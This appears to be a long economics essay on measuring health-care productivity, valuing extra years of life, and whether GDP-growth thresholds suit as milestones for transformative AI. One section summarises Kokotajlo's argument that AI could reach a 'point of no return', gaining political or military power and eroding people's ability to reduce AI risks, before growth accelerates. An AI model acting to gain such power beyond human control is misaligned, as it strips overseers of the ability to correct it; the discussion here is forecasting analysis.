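According to official figures, productivity in health care and social assistance fell by 0.4% a year between 1987 and 2018, while productivity in the whole economy rose by 0.9% a year. Taken literally, these figures mean that doctors and nurses achieved less with the same resources in 2018 than in 1987, despite progress in treating heart disease, cancer and HIV.

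The Bureau of Economic Analysis now also publishes figures for about 260 medical conditions (Ackley, Dunn and colleagues, 2026, *Productivity Growth in the U.S. Medical Care Sector*). In these accounts, output is the number of patients treated for a condition, and the price is the total spent on each patient in a year. A switch from surgery to pills therefore lowers the measured price, and useless extra tests raise it. But when a better treatment costs more, the accounts still record the extra spending as a higher price. Between 2000 and 2019, this condition-based price rose 1.4% a year faster than general inflation, compared with 0.45% for the official health price index.

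### Adjusting prices for results

To correct for better results, Ackley and colleagues subtract the value of the improvement from the new price:

adjusted price index = (new cost − value of a healthy year × extra healthy years) / old cost

The unit is the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, in which a year of perfect health counts as one and a year of illness counts as less. Sovaldi, the brand name of the hepatitis C cure sofosbuvir, shows how the formula works. In the studies they use, treatment with Sovaldi cost $105,488 and gave patients 9.4 QALYs. The older drug, interferon, cost $81,211 and gave 8.28. With a healthy year valued at $50,000, the index is:

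($105,488 − $50,000 × 1.12) / $81,211 = 0.61

So the price of treating hepatitis C fell by 39%, although the bill rose by 30%.

A value of $50,000 for a healthy year is low. At $150,000, the formula gives a negative price index, which makes no sense. One solution is to add the value of the improvement to the old cost instead of subtracting it from the new one. The index then falls by 58%, to 0.42, at $150,000 a year, but by only 23% at $50,000. The choice of formula therefore matters nearly as much as the value of a year.

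A simpler method would be to calculate the cost per QALY. Ackley and colleagues reject it with an example in which the price of cholesterol treatment rises from $1,000 to $2,000 and patients' life expectancy rises from 10 years to 15. The cost per year of life rises by a third, so treatment seems to have become more expensive. That conclusion is right only if five more years of life are worth about $670.

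Several teams have tried to adjust the national figures in this way. Dunn, Hall and Dauda (2022), in *Are Medical Care Prices Still Declining?*, combined more than 8,000 studies comparing the costs and benefits of treatments with estimates of how quickly new treatments spread. An earlier paper with the same main title, Dauda, Dunn and Hall (2020), compared methods of adjustment and found that valuing what patients gain was the most accurate.

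Cutler and colleagues built a "satellite account", a set of figures that supplements the official ones. They divided the health care of Americans aged 65 and over into 80 conditions. For each condition, they compared people who had it with similar people who didn't, to estimate how much of the change in spending and health came from treatment. Between 1999 and 2012, healthy life expectancy at 65 rose by about one year. They estimate that medical care added about 1.7 years, but obesity and other non-medical causes partly offset this gain.

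Ackley and colleagues worked from national totals instead. Expected lifetime spending for a person of unchanged health rose from $512,877 in 2000 to $673,483 in 2019, while life expectancy rose by two years. Each extra year therefore cost about $80,000, well below the usual value of a year of life. Their preferred estimate adjusts for years in poor health and for a population that was becoming less healthy for other reasons.

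| Study | What it measures | Official figure, per year | Adjusted figure, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn and colleagues | Prices relative to inflation, 2000–2017 | +0.53% | −1.33% |
| Ackley and colleagues | Prices relative to inflation, 2000–2019 | +0.45% | −1.29% |
| Ackley and colleagues | Productivity, 2000–2019 | +0.16% | +1.69% |
| Cutler and colleagues | Productivity for over-65s, 1999–2012 | about 0% | +1.5% |

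The methods differ enough that their agreement is reassuring. If official figures understate productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year in 17% of the economy, they understate growth in the whole economy by about a quarter of a point a year. Doubling productivity over a decade in a drug industry that makes up 2% of GDP would add less than that, 0.14 points a year.

The size of the correction is still very uncertain. Ackley and colleagues estimate it at anywhere from roughly zero to more than five points a year for the health sector, depending on the value of a healthy year and on how much of the increase in lifespan is due to medicine. They also caution that the adjusted figures measure patients' welfare, unlike the rest of the national accounts.

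Averages also hide large differences between treatments. Cutler and colleagues find that productivity grew very fast in care for heart disease and strokes, while spending on bone, joint and muscle problems rose quickly without much improvement in patients' health. Patents can also delay the gains. Ackley and colleagues cite a study of 13 conditions, many with expensive patented treatments, in which adjusted prices rose at first but are projected to fall substantially for 12 of the 13 once the patents expire. Patients might therefore wait a decade or more for most of the benefit of a drug that AI discovers.

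### What a year of life is worth

Years of life have no market price, so economists infer their value from choices about risk. Suppose 10,000 people each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying at work this year in return for $1,000 more pay. On average, one more of them will die, and together they receive $10 million. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It describes how people trade money against small risks, not how much a particular person would accept to die.

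Recent American estimates of the value of a statistical life run from $6 million to $20 million, according to Ackley and colleagues. A typical adult has about 40 years left, so $6 million works out to $150,000 per remaining year, without adjusting for people caring less about distant years than about the next one.

A year can be worth more than a person earns in it because people value their free time and being alive to enjoy what they buy. In the model that Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*, use, the value of a year is:

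value of a year = money value of enjoying that year's consumption and leisure + earnings − consumption

The last two terms are what the person saves. Saving makes a year more valuable because it pays for consumption in other years. A retired person saves nothing and may be running down her savings, but her year still has a large value because she enjoys it.

### A century of longer lives

American life expectancy rose by about 30 years during the twentieth century. In *The Health of Nations* (2002), Nordhaus valued that gain in two ways, multiplying either the fall in death rates or the rise in life expectancy by estimates of what people would pay for it. By either method, longer life was worth about as much as the measured growth in all other consumption.

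Nordhaus asked readers whether they would rather have the health of 1998 with the other living standards of 1948, or the reverse. The reverse would mean a modern house and car, but the antibiotics, heart treatment and infant death rates of the 1940s. Anyone who finds it hard to decide is agreeing with him that the gains in health and in other living standards are of similar size.

Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel at the University of Chicago built a fuller model. For each future year, they multiplied the value of living through it by the increase in the chance of being alive then, and added up the results, giving less weight to distant years. They found that the century's gains were worth more than $1.2 million to each American. In Chicago Booth's *The Value of Life*, Topel suggests imagining an offer of $1.2 million to swap your health for that of an average American in 1900. Anyone who would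 refuse should think the estimate is too low.

Health gains between 1970 and 2000 alone were worth about $3.2 trillion a year to the population of 2000, or roughly half of average annual GDP over the period, according to NBER's *The Value of Health and Longevity*. The comparison needs care because the $3.2 trillion is an addition to wealth. It includes the value of one year's health progress over people's whole remaining lives, while GDP measures a single year's production.

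Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, put longer life into the same units as income. They imagine someone who will live as a random person in some country, without knowing whether she will be rich or poor or how long she will live. They then ask what share of American consumption would make her equally happy to live in the United States. In the simplest version of their method, the part of the answer that comes from life expectancy is:

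percentage difference in life expectancy × value of a year of life, in years of consumption

In 2005, French people consumed 60% as much as Americans but lived about 80 years, 3.9% longer than the American 77. If a year of life is worth about 4.5 years of consumption, the longer life is worth 17.5% more consumption, which raises France from 60% of the American level to about 71%. Shorter working hours and lower inequality add roughly ten points each, and Jones and Klenow's full estimate for France is 92% of the American level.

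Across countries, their welfare measure has a correlation of 0.98 with GDP per person, so GDP is usually a good guide to which countries are better off. It is a worse guide to progress over time. Between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, welfare in their sample grew by an average of 3.1% a year, compared with 2.1% for income. Rising life expectancy added more than a percentage point to annual welfare growth in most of the world, which is about what the formula predicts if people gain two years of life each decade. So a steady flow of better medicine could plausibly raise welfare growth by half without changing income growth.

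### The value of slower ageing

Scott and colleagues use a similar model to compare gains in lifespan and health. They set the value of a statistical life at $11.5 million for adults between 25 and 65, and calculate what people of different ages would pay for three kinds of improvement. In the first, people live a year longer but their health declines at the usual rate. In the second, they die at the usual age but gain a year's worth of good health. In the third, ageing slows enough to add a year of life, so people are also healthier at each age.

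| Age now | Longer life only | Better health only | Slower ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $142,000 | $329,000 | $263,000 |
| 40 | $199,000 | $430,000 | $334,000 |
| 60 | $258,000 | $537,000 | $379,000 |
| 80 | $288,000 | $654,000 | $380,000 |

An extra year of life in frailty is worth much less than an extra year in good health. Older people would pay more than younger people in every column, mostly because they are more likely to reach the years that improve and will reach them sooner.

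Scott and colleagues value one extra year of life from slower ageing at $38 trillion for the United States, and ten extra years at $367 trillion. These are one-time sums that cover everyone alive in 2017 and people not yet born. At an interest rate of 2%, the larger sum is equivalent to $7.2 trillion a year, about a third of 2019 GDP.

Slowing ageing is worth more than curing a single disease because it reduces many risks at once. A woman cured of cancer at 85 may die of heart disease at 87, so each cure is worth more when the risk from other diseases also falls. The value of slowing ageing also falls only slowly as people gain more years, because better health makes a longer life more attractive. But the estimates depend heavily on the method. An earlier study by Dana Goldman and colleagues valued 2.2 extra years at $7.1 trillion for people over 51. Scott and colleagues still get $21 trillion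 after adjusting their own figure for a similar age group, discount rate and value of life. They attribute the rest of the gap to the earlier study's assumption that ageing slows gradually.

### One extra year for 340 million people

Suppose new drugs give each of 340 million Americans one more year of life, and each year is worth $150,000:

340 million × $150,000 = $51 trillion

US GDP is about $32 trillion a year, so the extra year of life seems to be worth more than a year and a half of national output. Doubling the productivity of a drug industry that makes up 2% of GDP raises output by 1.4%, or about $450 billion a year. The extra year looks more than a hundred times as valuable.

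Most of that ratio comes from comparing a lifetime total with an annual flow. The country would gain the 340 million extra years over about 80 years, as the people now alive grow old, which averages 4.25 million a year. At $150,000 each, they are worth about $640 billion a year, or 2% of GDP. That is somewhat more than the gain from doubling drug productivity, but far less than a hundred times as much.

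Discounting gives much the same answer. The average American would wait about 40 years for the extra year of life. At a discount rate of 2% a year, $51 trillion in 40 years is worth about $23 trillion today, and $450 billion a year forever is worth about $22 trillion.

The $150,000 figure is at the low end, and the calculation assumes that health doesn't improve before the extra year. In their later international study, Scott and colleagues use a higher value of life and assume healthier ageing, and they get 4% to 5% of GDP a year. So one more year of life for everybody is worth between 2% and 5% of GDP every year.

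Very little of this gain would appear in GDP, although it would be worth at least $640 billion a year. If only 2% of the people living the extra years had jobs, as with the cure at 82, total output would rise by about 0.05% and GDP per person would fall by about 1.2%, so living standards would appear to fall slightly.

Even counted at its full value, though, one extra year of life would add only 0.1 to 0.25 percentage points to annual growth if drug companies took twenty years to deliver it. On Scott and colleagues' estimate, ten extra years over the same period would add about 1.5 points.

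### Objections to these values

The most serious objection is that the value assigned to a year of life depends on income. People can only pay with money they have, so a year of life in a country with a tenth of America's income gets roughly a tenth of the value. Used carelessly, these figures would make a drug that slightly extends the lives of rich pensioners look better than a cure for malaria.

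When Jones and Klenow value years of life at what people in a poor country can consume, it makes little difference whether they live 50 years or 80, a result the paper says "seems extreme". Valuing the same years at American living standards makes the loss from shorter lives very large. Jones and Klenow report the first version because it is more cautious, so their main results probably understate what better medicine is worth in the poorest countries.

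Age raises a similar difficulty, because no calculation can settle which way of valuing lives at different ages is fair. A drug that saves 85-year-olds gets the same credit as one that saves children if every life has the same value, but much less if every year of life does. In 2003, the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped using a lower value for people over 70 after newspapers called it a "senior death discount". In Scott and colleagues' model, by contrast, 80-year-olds would pay the most for a small gain in life expectancy.

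Governments also can't tax or spend the value of a longer life. If retired people live another year, pension funds need more cash, and the $150,000 that year is valued at doesn't provide any of it. These valuations can help a health service decide whether a drug is worth its price, but they don't show whether the country can afford it.

The value of a year of life in the formula above already includes the person's earnings, so adding the rise in GDP to the value of the extra years would count those earnings twice. This hardly matters for the cure at 82, because a million extra years are worth $150 billion and add about $4 billion to GDP. The cure at 45 adds about $100 billion to GDP, so summing the two figures would greatly exaggerate its benefit. Jones and Klenow acknowledge a subtler overlap in welfare measures, which count spending on health care, food and shelter as consumption even though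 part of its purpose is to make people live longer.

These objections affect how large the gain is, but they don't justify valuing an extra year of life at zero, as GDP in effect does.

### Whether growth rates still add up to welfare

Chain-weighted growth counts each improvement at the prices of its time. But Coey notes that adding up the annual rates is enough only if people divide their spending the same way at every income level, which economists call homothetic preferences.

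The share of income people spend on each good changes as they get richer. Poor families spend a larger share on food, and rich countries spend a larger share on health care. Suppose a family spends 60% of its income on food when it is poor and 20% once its income has doubled, and the price of food also halves. For simplicity, assume the price drop itself doesn't change these shares. If food gets cheaper while the family is still poor, adding up the growth rates makes it 3 times as well off by the end. If food gets cheaper after its income has doubled, the total is only 2.3 times. The family starts and finishes with the same income and prices in both cases, so the total depends partly on the order of events.

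Robert Hall and Charles Jones argued in 2007 that as people get richer, another car or holiday adds less and less to their lives, while another year of life doesn't lose value in the same way. People would then choose to spend a growing share of their income on health. A cure that arrives in 2060 could be worth much more to them than the same cure today, even relative to their higher incomes.

Even with homothetic preferences, the sum would leave out most of the value of living longer, because GDP per person divides one year's output by the number of people alive that year. Someone who lives to 90 on $50,000 a year has the same living standard by that measure as someone who dies at 60 on the same income.

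## Growth rates as milestones for transformative AI

Several of the best-known definitions of transformative AI depend on economic growth alone, so AI could greatly lengthen people's lives without meeting them.

### Five definitions

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Kokotajlo (2020) called this the standard definition in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, which argues against it. Because Cotra assumes people use the software wherever it is profitable, slow regulators and cautious companies can't delay her milestone.

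Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses world output to describe how suddenly AI changes the economy. He calls a takeoff "slow" if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 18.9% a year, and other people use this doubling by itself as a milestone. Past growth has usually followed the slow pattern. The research group AI Impacts finds only two periods, both before 3000 BC, when world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long.

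Tom Davidson set a higher threshold in a 2021 report, defining explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. At that rate the economy doubles about every 2.6 years. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu use the same threshold, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine nine objections to growth this fast, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules it out. Their argument is about AI that can replace human labour in general.

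In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He did not specify a growth rate. His definition includes AI systems that work as scientists and invent another technology, if that technology then drives the transition.

In 2022 Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone proposed three levels of transformative AI. The lowest, narrowly transformative AI, makes practically irreversible changes to one part of society, such as warfare or education. At the next level the changes affect most of the important aspects of life, and at the highest they are as radical as those of the industrial revolution.

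| Definition | What has to happen | Could a revolution confined to medicine meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | World growth would become ten times as fast if people used the software wherever it paid | No |
| Christiano | World output doubles in four years | No |
| Davidson | World output grows by more than 30% a year | No |
| Karnofsky | A transition comparable to the industrial revolution | Possibly |
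| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's narrow level | Practically irreversible change in one part of society | Yes |

Whether new drugs could be comparable to the industrial revolution depends on what they do. A cure for one common cancer wouldn't be, but drugs that kept nearly everyone healthy past 100 might be. In contrast, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's narrow level is so easy to meet that it is hard to say when AI meets it. AlphaFold, for example, has arguably already changed structural biology permanently.

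### A 185,000-fold improvement

Suppose drugs stay at 2% of GDP however cheap they become, and the rest of the economy keeps delivering its usual 2% growth. To lift growth to 30% for one year, drug productivity would have to rise by a factor of:

e^[(ln 1.30 − ln 1.02) / 0.02] = e^12.13 ≈ 185,000

To keep growth at 30%, it would have to do the same the next year. The other growth thresholds are just as far out of reach.

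| Milestone | Growth needed | Rise in drug productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold acceleration, from 2% | 20% a year | 3,400-fold in a year |
| Output doubles in four years | 18.9% a year | 2,150-fold every year for four years |
| Explosive growth | 30% a year | 185,000-fold in a year |
| Output doubles in one year | 100% a year | 420 trillion-fold in a year |

Even these absurd numbers overstate what drugs could contribute, because if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, infinite productivity would raise GDP by only about 4% in total. A bigger industry would need smaller productivity gains. If all of American health care kept a constant weight of 17% of GDP, its productivity would have to rise a little more than fourfold each year to produce 30% growth. An industry whose productivity doubled every year would need a weight of 35% to produce the same growth.

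AI that does ordinary work could push growth past these thresholds much more easily. In the model behind Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of all economically useful tasks, and it passes 30% a year somewhere between about 50% and 70% automation. Research of all kinds makes up far less than 30% of paid work.

Whether the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year depends on how fast AI output grows. The blog post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve steadily for years without a large effect on GDP until shortly before it takes over most production. A reply to the post considers a case in which AI is a perfect substitute for people and its output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times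 as much. AI produces almost nothing four years before it matches human output, so with a little growth in human output, the economy doubles over those four years. If AI output instead grew tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling would come when AI went from 12.5% to 125% of human output, and the economy would have grown by only about 22% in the previous four years.

Medicine resembles neither case, because no quantity of drugs can stand in for food and housing.

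The thresholds are also far above the growth rates of the revolutions that inspired them. British output grew by only about 2% a year at the height of the industrial revolution. Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) makes a similar point about the half-century after 1870, which transformed daily life without, as far as the post's author knows, any extreme growth figures. Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI with the industrial revolution in terms of acceleration. The world's growth rate once rose roughly tenfold, and another tenfold rise would take it to about 30%.

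Ordinary growth also changes the world if it lasts. At 3.5% a year, the world economy would be about 30 times as large after a century. The historian Ian Morris, whom the Foundation for American Innovation quotes, thinks this would require profound changes, since producing 30 times as much would take more of today's resources than the world has. Those changes could happen without growth reaching any of the thresholds in the table.

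### When the change comes before the growth

Kokotajlo cares less about living standards than about a "point of no return", after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He argues that AI could cause it years before or after growth accelerates. Faster growth and the point of no return may require different AI abilities, and the delay between AI gaining those abilities and the result may also differ. So anyone who uses growth to date the point of no return has to show that the abilities are closely related and that the delays are similar.

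He lists many ways AI could become powerful before economic growth speeds up. AI might become good at politics or war before it is cheap enough to do most people's jobs. Rival governments might keep their best systems to themselves. Faster growth also requires new products, tests and factories, which can take years.

In one scenario, a human-level AI costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It does little for the economy because it is far too expensive for work such as answering customers' calls. But a thousand hours would cost $10 million, a bargain if it identified which protein a drug company should target before the company spent hundreds of millions on trials.

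Kokotajlo answers several objections in another version of the essay. One is that GDP is concrete and easy to measure. He prefers a vague definition of the right thing to a precise definition of the wrong one, but he accepts that the market value of leading AI companies might be a better measure than GDP. Another is that AI can be useful in far more ways than it can cause a catastrophe, so some extra growth should come before a catastrophe. He replies that by the time AI has automated, say, 30% of human tasks, it may already be able to do something irreversible.

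In the comments, Matthew Barnett adds that new general-purpose technologies can slow growth at first, because reorganising is expensive for companies. This strengthens Kokotajlo's case. Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first. According to Kokotajlo, one reason he expected this was that companies will develop AI products much faster than past products, so each could speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better version exists. That argument is good for software but weak for drugs, because they have to go through years of trials.

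Kokotajlo points out that European powers already controlled the oceans and much of the Americas by 1700, when world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* replies that growth in the leading countries was extraordinary by then. Britain's population had been growing by 0.14% a year. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, whereas the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold. Kokotajlo conceded that the industrial revolution supported his view less than he had thought. Whether growth had accelerated by 1700 depends on whose growth you measure, since Britain's sped up well before the world average did.

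His general argument still holds despite this concession, because it requires only that the delays could differ. It doesn't establish how likely a large gap is, and he says the arguments aren't conclusive.

### The case for keeping GDP

GDP covers every industry, so a forecaster can't claim success by picking the one field where AI did best. It is also much harder to game than an AI benchmark. A company can train its model on questions like those in a test, but it can't easily alter the tax records, customs forms and business surveys that statisticians use. Output growing by 30% a year would also require electricity, factories and goods that people could see for themselves.

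These are good reasons to trust a high growth rate for the world, but a single country's figure can mislead. Ireland initially reported growth of 26% for 2015, largely because a few multinational companies had moved intellectual property and other assets there. This problem doesn't affect world GDP, because assets that move into one country leave another.

Real resources can also go into things that don't improve daily life. The Bureau of Economic Analysis puts US growth at more than 17% in 1941, almost 19% in 1942 and 17% in 1943, when factories were making tanks and aircraft for the Second World War. Those figures correctly measured an enormous increase in production, but they would be a bad guide to how well Americans were living or how much science had advanced.

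### Prices after the revolution

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that statisticians value goods at the new prices after a huge technological jump, so whatever became very cheap counts for little. GDP figures then mostly reflect goods that technology hasn't changed, such as paintings by old masters. He concludes that smooth GDP growth in the past is almost no evidence that AI progress will be smooth.

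He is right that GDP is a poor measure of what technology such as AI can do, because it gives little weight to goods that become cheap. But that low weight mostly makes GDP a better measure of how much people have gained. In the economy of houses and code, coders became 10,000 times as productive while real GDP less than quadrupled, and people really were less than four times as rich, because they had little use for so much extra code. Similarly, few people would want GDP to soar if somebody invented a way to make souvenir spoons a million times more cheaply.

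Wentworth suggests measuring output at the prices of an earlier year, such as 1960, to see how strange the present would have looked to people then. The economist Philip Trammell doubts this would work. If caviar became very cheap and somebody built a car that ran on it, output at the old prices could rise enormously even though life was much the same.

Trammell has his own example, which is more troubling because it involves a new product that makes everyone better off:

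- At first people have only one good, and its output grows by 2% a year.
- AI then makes all production grow by 30% a year and creates a second good. People never tire of the second good, so all the extra capacity goes into making it. After 14 years the old good is only 1/67 of spending.
- From then on, output of the old good doubles every year, but nobody can make the new good any more efficiently.

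Growth is then 100% × 1/67, or about 1.5% a year, lower than before AI arrived. If nobody had invented the new good, growth would be 100% a year, but people would be much worse off.

This is close to the cost disease, except that the slow industry didn't exist beforehand. A treatment for ageing could be such a product. If it needed a nurse's constant attention and people spent nearly all their money on it, the economy would grow about as fast as nursing improves. Trammell's example shows that radical improvement in technology need not produce fast measured growth, even if statisticians make no mistakes. He doesn't think it is a strong reason to expect slow growth after full automation.

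### AI results and economic growth in 2025 and 2026

Early in 2026, an OpenAI model helped derive a new result in theoretical physics. Later that year, an OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* contrasted this kind of progress with AI's weak effect on output.

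Later evidence hasn't changed that picture much. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff study published by Carollo, Crane and colleagues on 12 November 2026, finds only a small effect on total productivity growth so far. They think the recent improvement in US productivity is mostly due to causes that predate generative AI. Effects on jobs are also small and mixed, and most companies use AI lightly or not at all. Carollo and colleagues still expect large and lasting productivity effects, and cite the Navier–Stokes result and AlphaFold as examples of AI already speeding up research.

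Most of their analysis dates from June, and other economists see a slightly larger, though still small, effect of AI on productivity. Imas wrote in March, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, that newly revised national figures were showing signs of gains from AI. Furman (2026) also believes, in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, that AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but says the effect is hard to see.

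This is only a partial test of whether discoveries raise growth, because theorems aren't sold and a drug molecule that AI designed in 2026 would probably not reach patients until the mid-2030s. But these two years show that AI can produce historic scientific results while the economy remains far below all the growth thresholds.

### An AI economy that GDP hardly registers

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. Computing capacity more than tripled each year. After adjusting for improvements in the models, the paper finds that AI production grew by over 2,000% a year.

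The adjustment for quality comes from prices. The lowest price per unit of text for a given level of performance fell about 97% a year. Answers also got longer, so Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the effective price fell 94% a year, which means a dollar bought about 16 times as much as it had a year earlier.

So little of this appears in GDP for two main reasons. Most AI services are intermediate inputs, like the bakery's flour, so GDP includes them only through the final products that companies use them to make. Prices also fell almost as fast as quantities rose, so the sector stayed small in dollar terms. Korinek and McKelvey calculate an "AI GDP", the value that AI computing adds after paying for inputs such as electricity and staff. It was about $250 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines.

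Their figures also show that the choice of prices matters when AI output changes this quickly. At 2023 prices, AI GDP rose by about $1.1 trillion in 2024, or nearly 4% of US GDP. At 2024 prices, it rose by about $0.1 trillion, or 0.3%. The national accounts would use the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which gives about two percentage points of extra growth. This matches Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound for 2024, which rises to four points for 2025.

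Korinek and McKelvey reach these bounds by assuming that every improvement in AI passes straight into final output, which is very unlikely. A model that scores twice as well on a benchmark doesn't make an office twice as productive, and many people use powerful models for simple tasks. Korinek and McKelvey worry about a later period, when AI may replace human labour instead of assisting it, and its output could begin to raise GDP abruptly. They don't claim that measurement errors noticeably distort total GDP today.

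### How a building boom raises growth

If a company spends $100 billion on a data centre, including $75 billion on imported equipment, investment rises by $100 billion, but statisticians subtract the imports, so GDP rises by $25 billion. GDP rises by the same amount that year whether the computers are later used to discover a cure for cancer or sit idle.

The effect on growth also fades unless spending keeps rising. If the company spends another $100 billion the next year, GDP stays $25 billion higher but doesn't grow further, and if the company stops spending, GDP falls back.

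The US boom has been large enough to affect growth in this way. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, estimate that investment in technology added more than one percentage point to annualised growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting imports. Over the first nine months of the year, its net contribution was about 20% of growth. They also estimate that value added in technology industries, which includes services as well as new equipment, accounted for about 40% of growth in the first half of the year. Those industries do much besides AI, so this figure probably overstates AI's share.

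Furman uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. He assumes that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, and finds that the boom by itself had raised the level of GDP by only about 0.3%. The rise in share prices that came with it made people richer and more willing to spend, which brings the total to about 0.6%. These estimates exclude any productivity gains from using AI.

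If the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, according to Furman's model. This could happen even if scientists were making better use of AI than ever.

Since ChatGPT's launch, the combined value of seven companies has more than tripled, accounting for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies. By the measure that Kokotajlo prefers to GDP, there has already been a large change, though share prices reflect investors' hopes as well as what AI has done.

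Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) reports that data centres could require investment of 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032, up from about 2.5% now by Furman's count. With three-quarters of the increase spent on imports, this would directly raise GDP by about another 0.3%.

A boom like this could mislead someone who treats 4% growth as a sign of transformative AI. It couldn't reach a 30% threshold, because with the same import share, data-centre spending would have to rise by more than the whole of GDP in one year. A high threshold therefore prevents this false alarm, but it also guarantees that a revolution in medicine alone won't count as transformative.

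### A bet on 15% growth

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ enormously. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, contrasts Acemoglu's forecast of an extra 0.1 percentage points a year with forecasts of 7% growth from the investment firm ARK Invest and more than 20% from Epoch AI. People in the AI industry often expect double-digit growth. Dario Amodei has suggested 10% to 15% a year, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30% or more.

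Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend starting with the level of income, by asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. Doubling income in that time would be a huge change, but it takes growth of only 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, people would be ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30.

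Moll and Imas are very optimistic about AI's abilities. They also accept that standard economic theory permits explosive growth if machines can replace labour. But they think double-digit growth would require all of the following:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Companies invest enough to produce the extra output, and somebody buys it.
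- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, so technology itself improves explosively.

They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. A tool that only discovers drugs, however good, would fail the first condition and probably the second.

They have bet that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The country hasn't grown that fast since the Second World War. But their main argument is about 10% growth, so if growth reached 12%, that argument would have failed and they could still win the bet. They would also win if AI had cured Alzheimer's and most cancers by 2033 and growth were still 2%.

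Even Anthropic's economic scenarios don't clearly point to losing the bet. Moll and Imas note that growth reaches double digits only in the "extreme" scenario, not in the "modest" or "substantial" ones. If the population grew by 0.5% a year, the 15% growth in Korinek, Jones and colleagues' extreme scenario would be about 14.4% per person, just under the threshold.

### What to measure instead

*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a short blog post, gives the example of computers replacing typists. The number of people working as typists would have shown this change, but GDP wouldn't have. Medicine has similar direct measures, and each has its own weaknesses.

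| Milestone | Delay after AI finds a drug | Cost of measuring | Ease of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved therapies | About ten years | Almost none | Easy to count, harder to judge their value |
| Life expectancy | Ten years, plus time for doctors to adopt the drug | Low, where countries register deaths | Easy to check, hard to attribute to AI |
| Disease burden | Similar, plus a few years to compile the data | High | Difficult, because much of the data is estimated |
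| Welfare-equivalent growth | Similar to life expectancy | Moderate | Depends on the value given to a year of life |

Regulators publish every approval, so anyone can count new drugs within days. But a raw count gives the fifth psoriasis pill the same weight as the first treatment for a fatal disease, and a regulator could raise the total by lowering its standards. Counting only drugs that prolong life in a large trial, or that treat a previously untreatable disease, would mostly avoid both problems. A forecaster who wants an earlier sign could watch the share of AI-designed drugs that pass Phase 2 trials.

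Life expectancy reflects what people die of, but it also changes for reasons unrelated to drug discovery. In the United States it fell from 78.8 years in 2019 to 76.4 in 2021 because of Covid and drug overdoses, then recovered most of the loss by 2023. Even a huge success in drug discovery might not stand out from changes like these. Eliminating every cancer death would add only about three years, since many of the people saved would soon die of something else.

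Researchers usually measure disease burden in disability-adjusted life-years, which add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with an illness, weighted by how severe it is. A cure for arthritis would reduce disease burden, though it might not prolong anyone's life. But many poor countries have few reliable records, so researchers fill the gaps with statistical models, and the severity weights come from surveys of people's opinions.

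Welfare-equivalent growth converts longer life into the same units as income, as Jones and Klenow do. It is the closest substitute for GDP growth and the only measure in the table that could, in principle, use the same thresholds. But those thresholds would be hard to reach through medicine alone. If life expectancy rose by a full year every year, starting from 79 years, it would grow by 1.27%. That would add about 5.7 percentage points to welfare growth if a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption. Reaching 30% would take about five extra years of life expectancy every year. Anyone who switches from GDP to a welfare measure should therefore lower the threshold too.

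Death rates from particular diseases may be the best compromise. American deaths from HIV fell by about two-thirds between 1995 and 1998, after doctors began treating patients with combinations of drugs. The change was fast, cheap to measure and easy to attribute. US economic growth was also strong in those years, but that was because of computers, and nobody could have learned from the growth figures that HIV had become treatable.

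### Two dates for one forecaster

Suppose a forecaster says AI will have transformed medicine when age-adjusted death rates from three of the ten leading causes of death have halved from their 2025 levels. She says it will have transformed growth when world output rises by more than 30% in a year.

| | Medicine | Growth |
|---|---|---|
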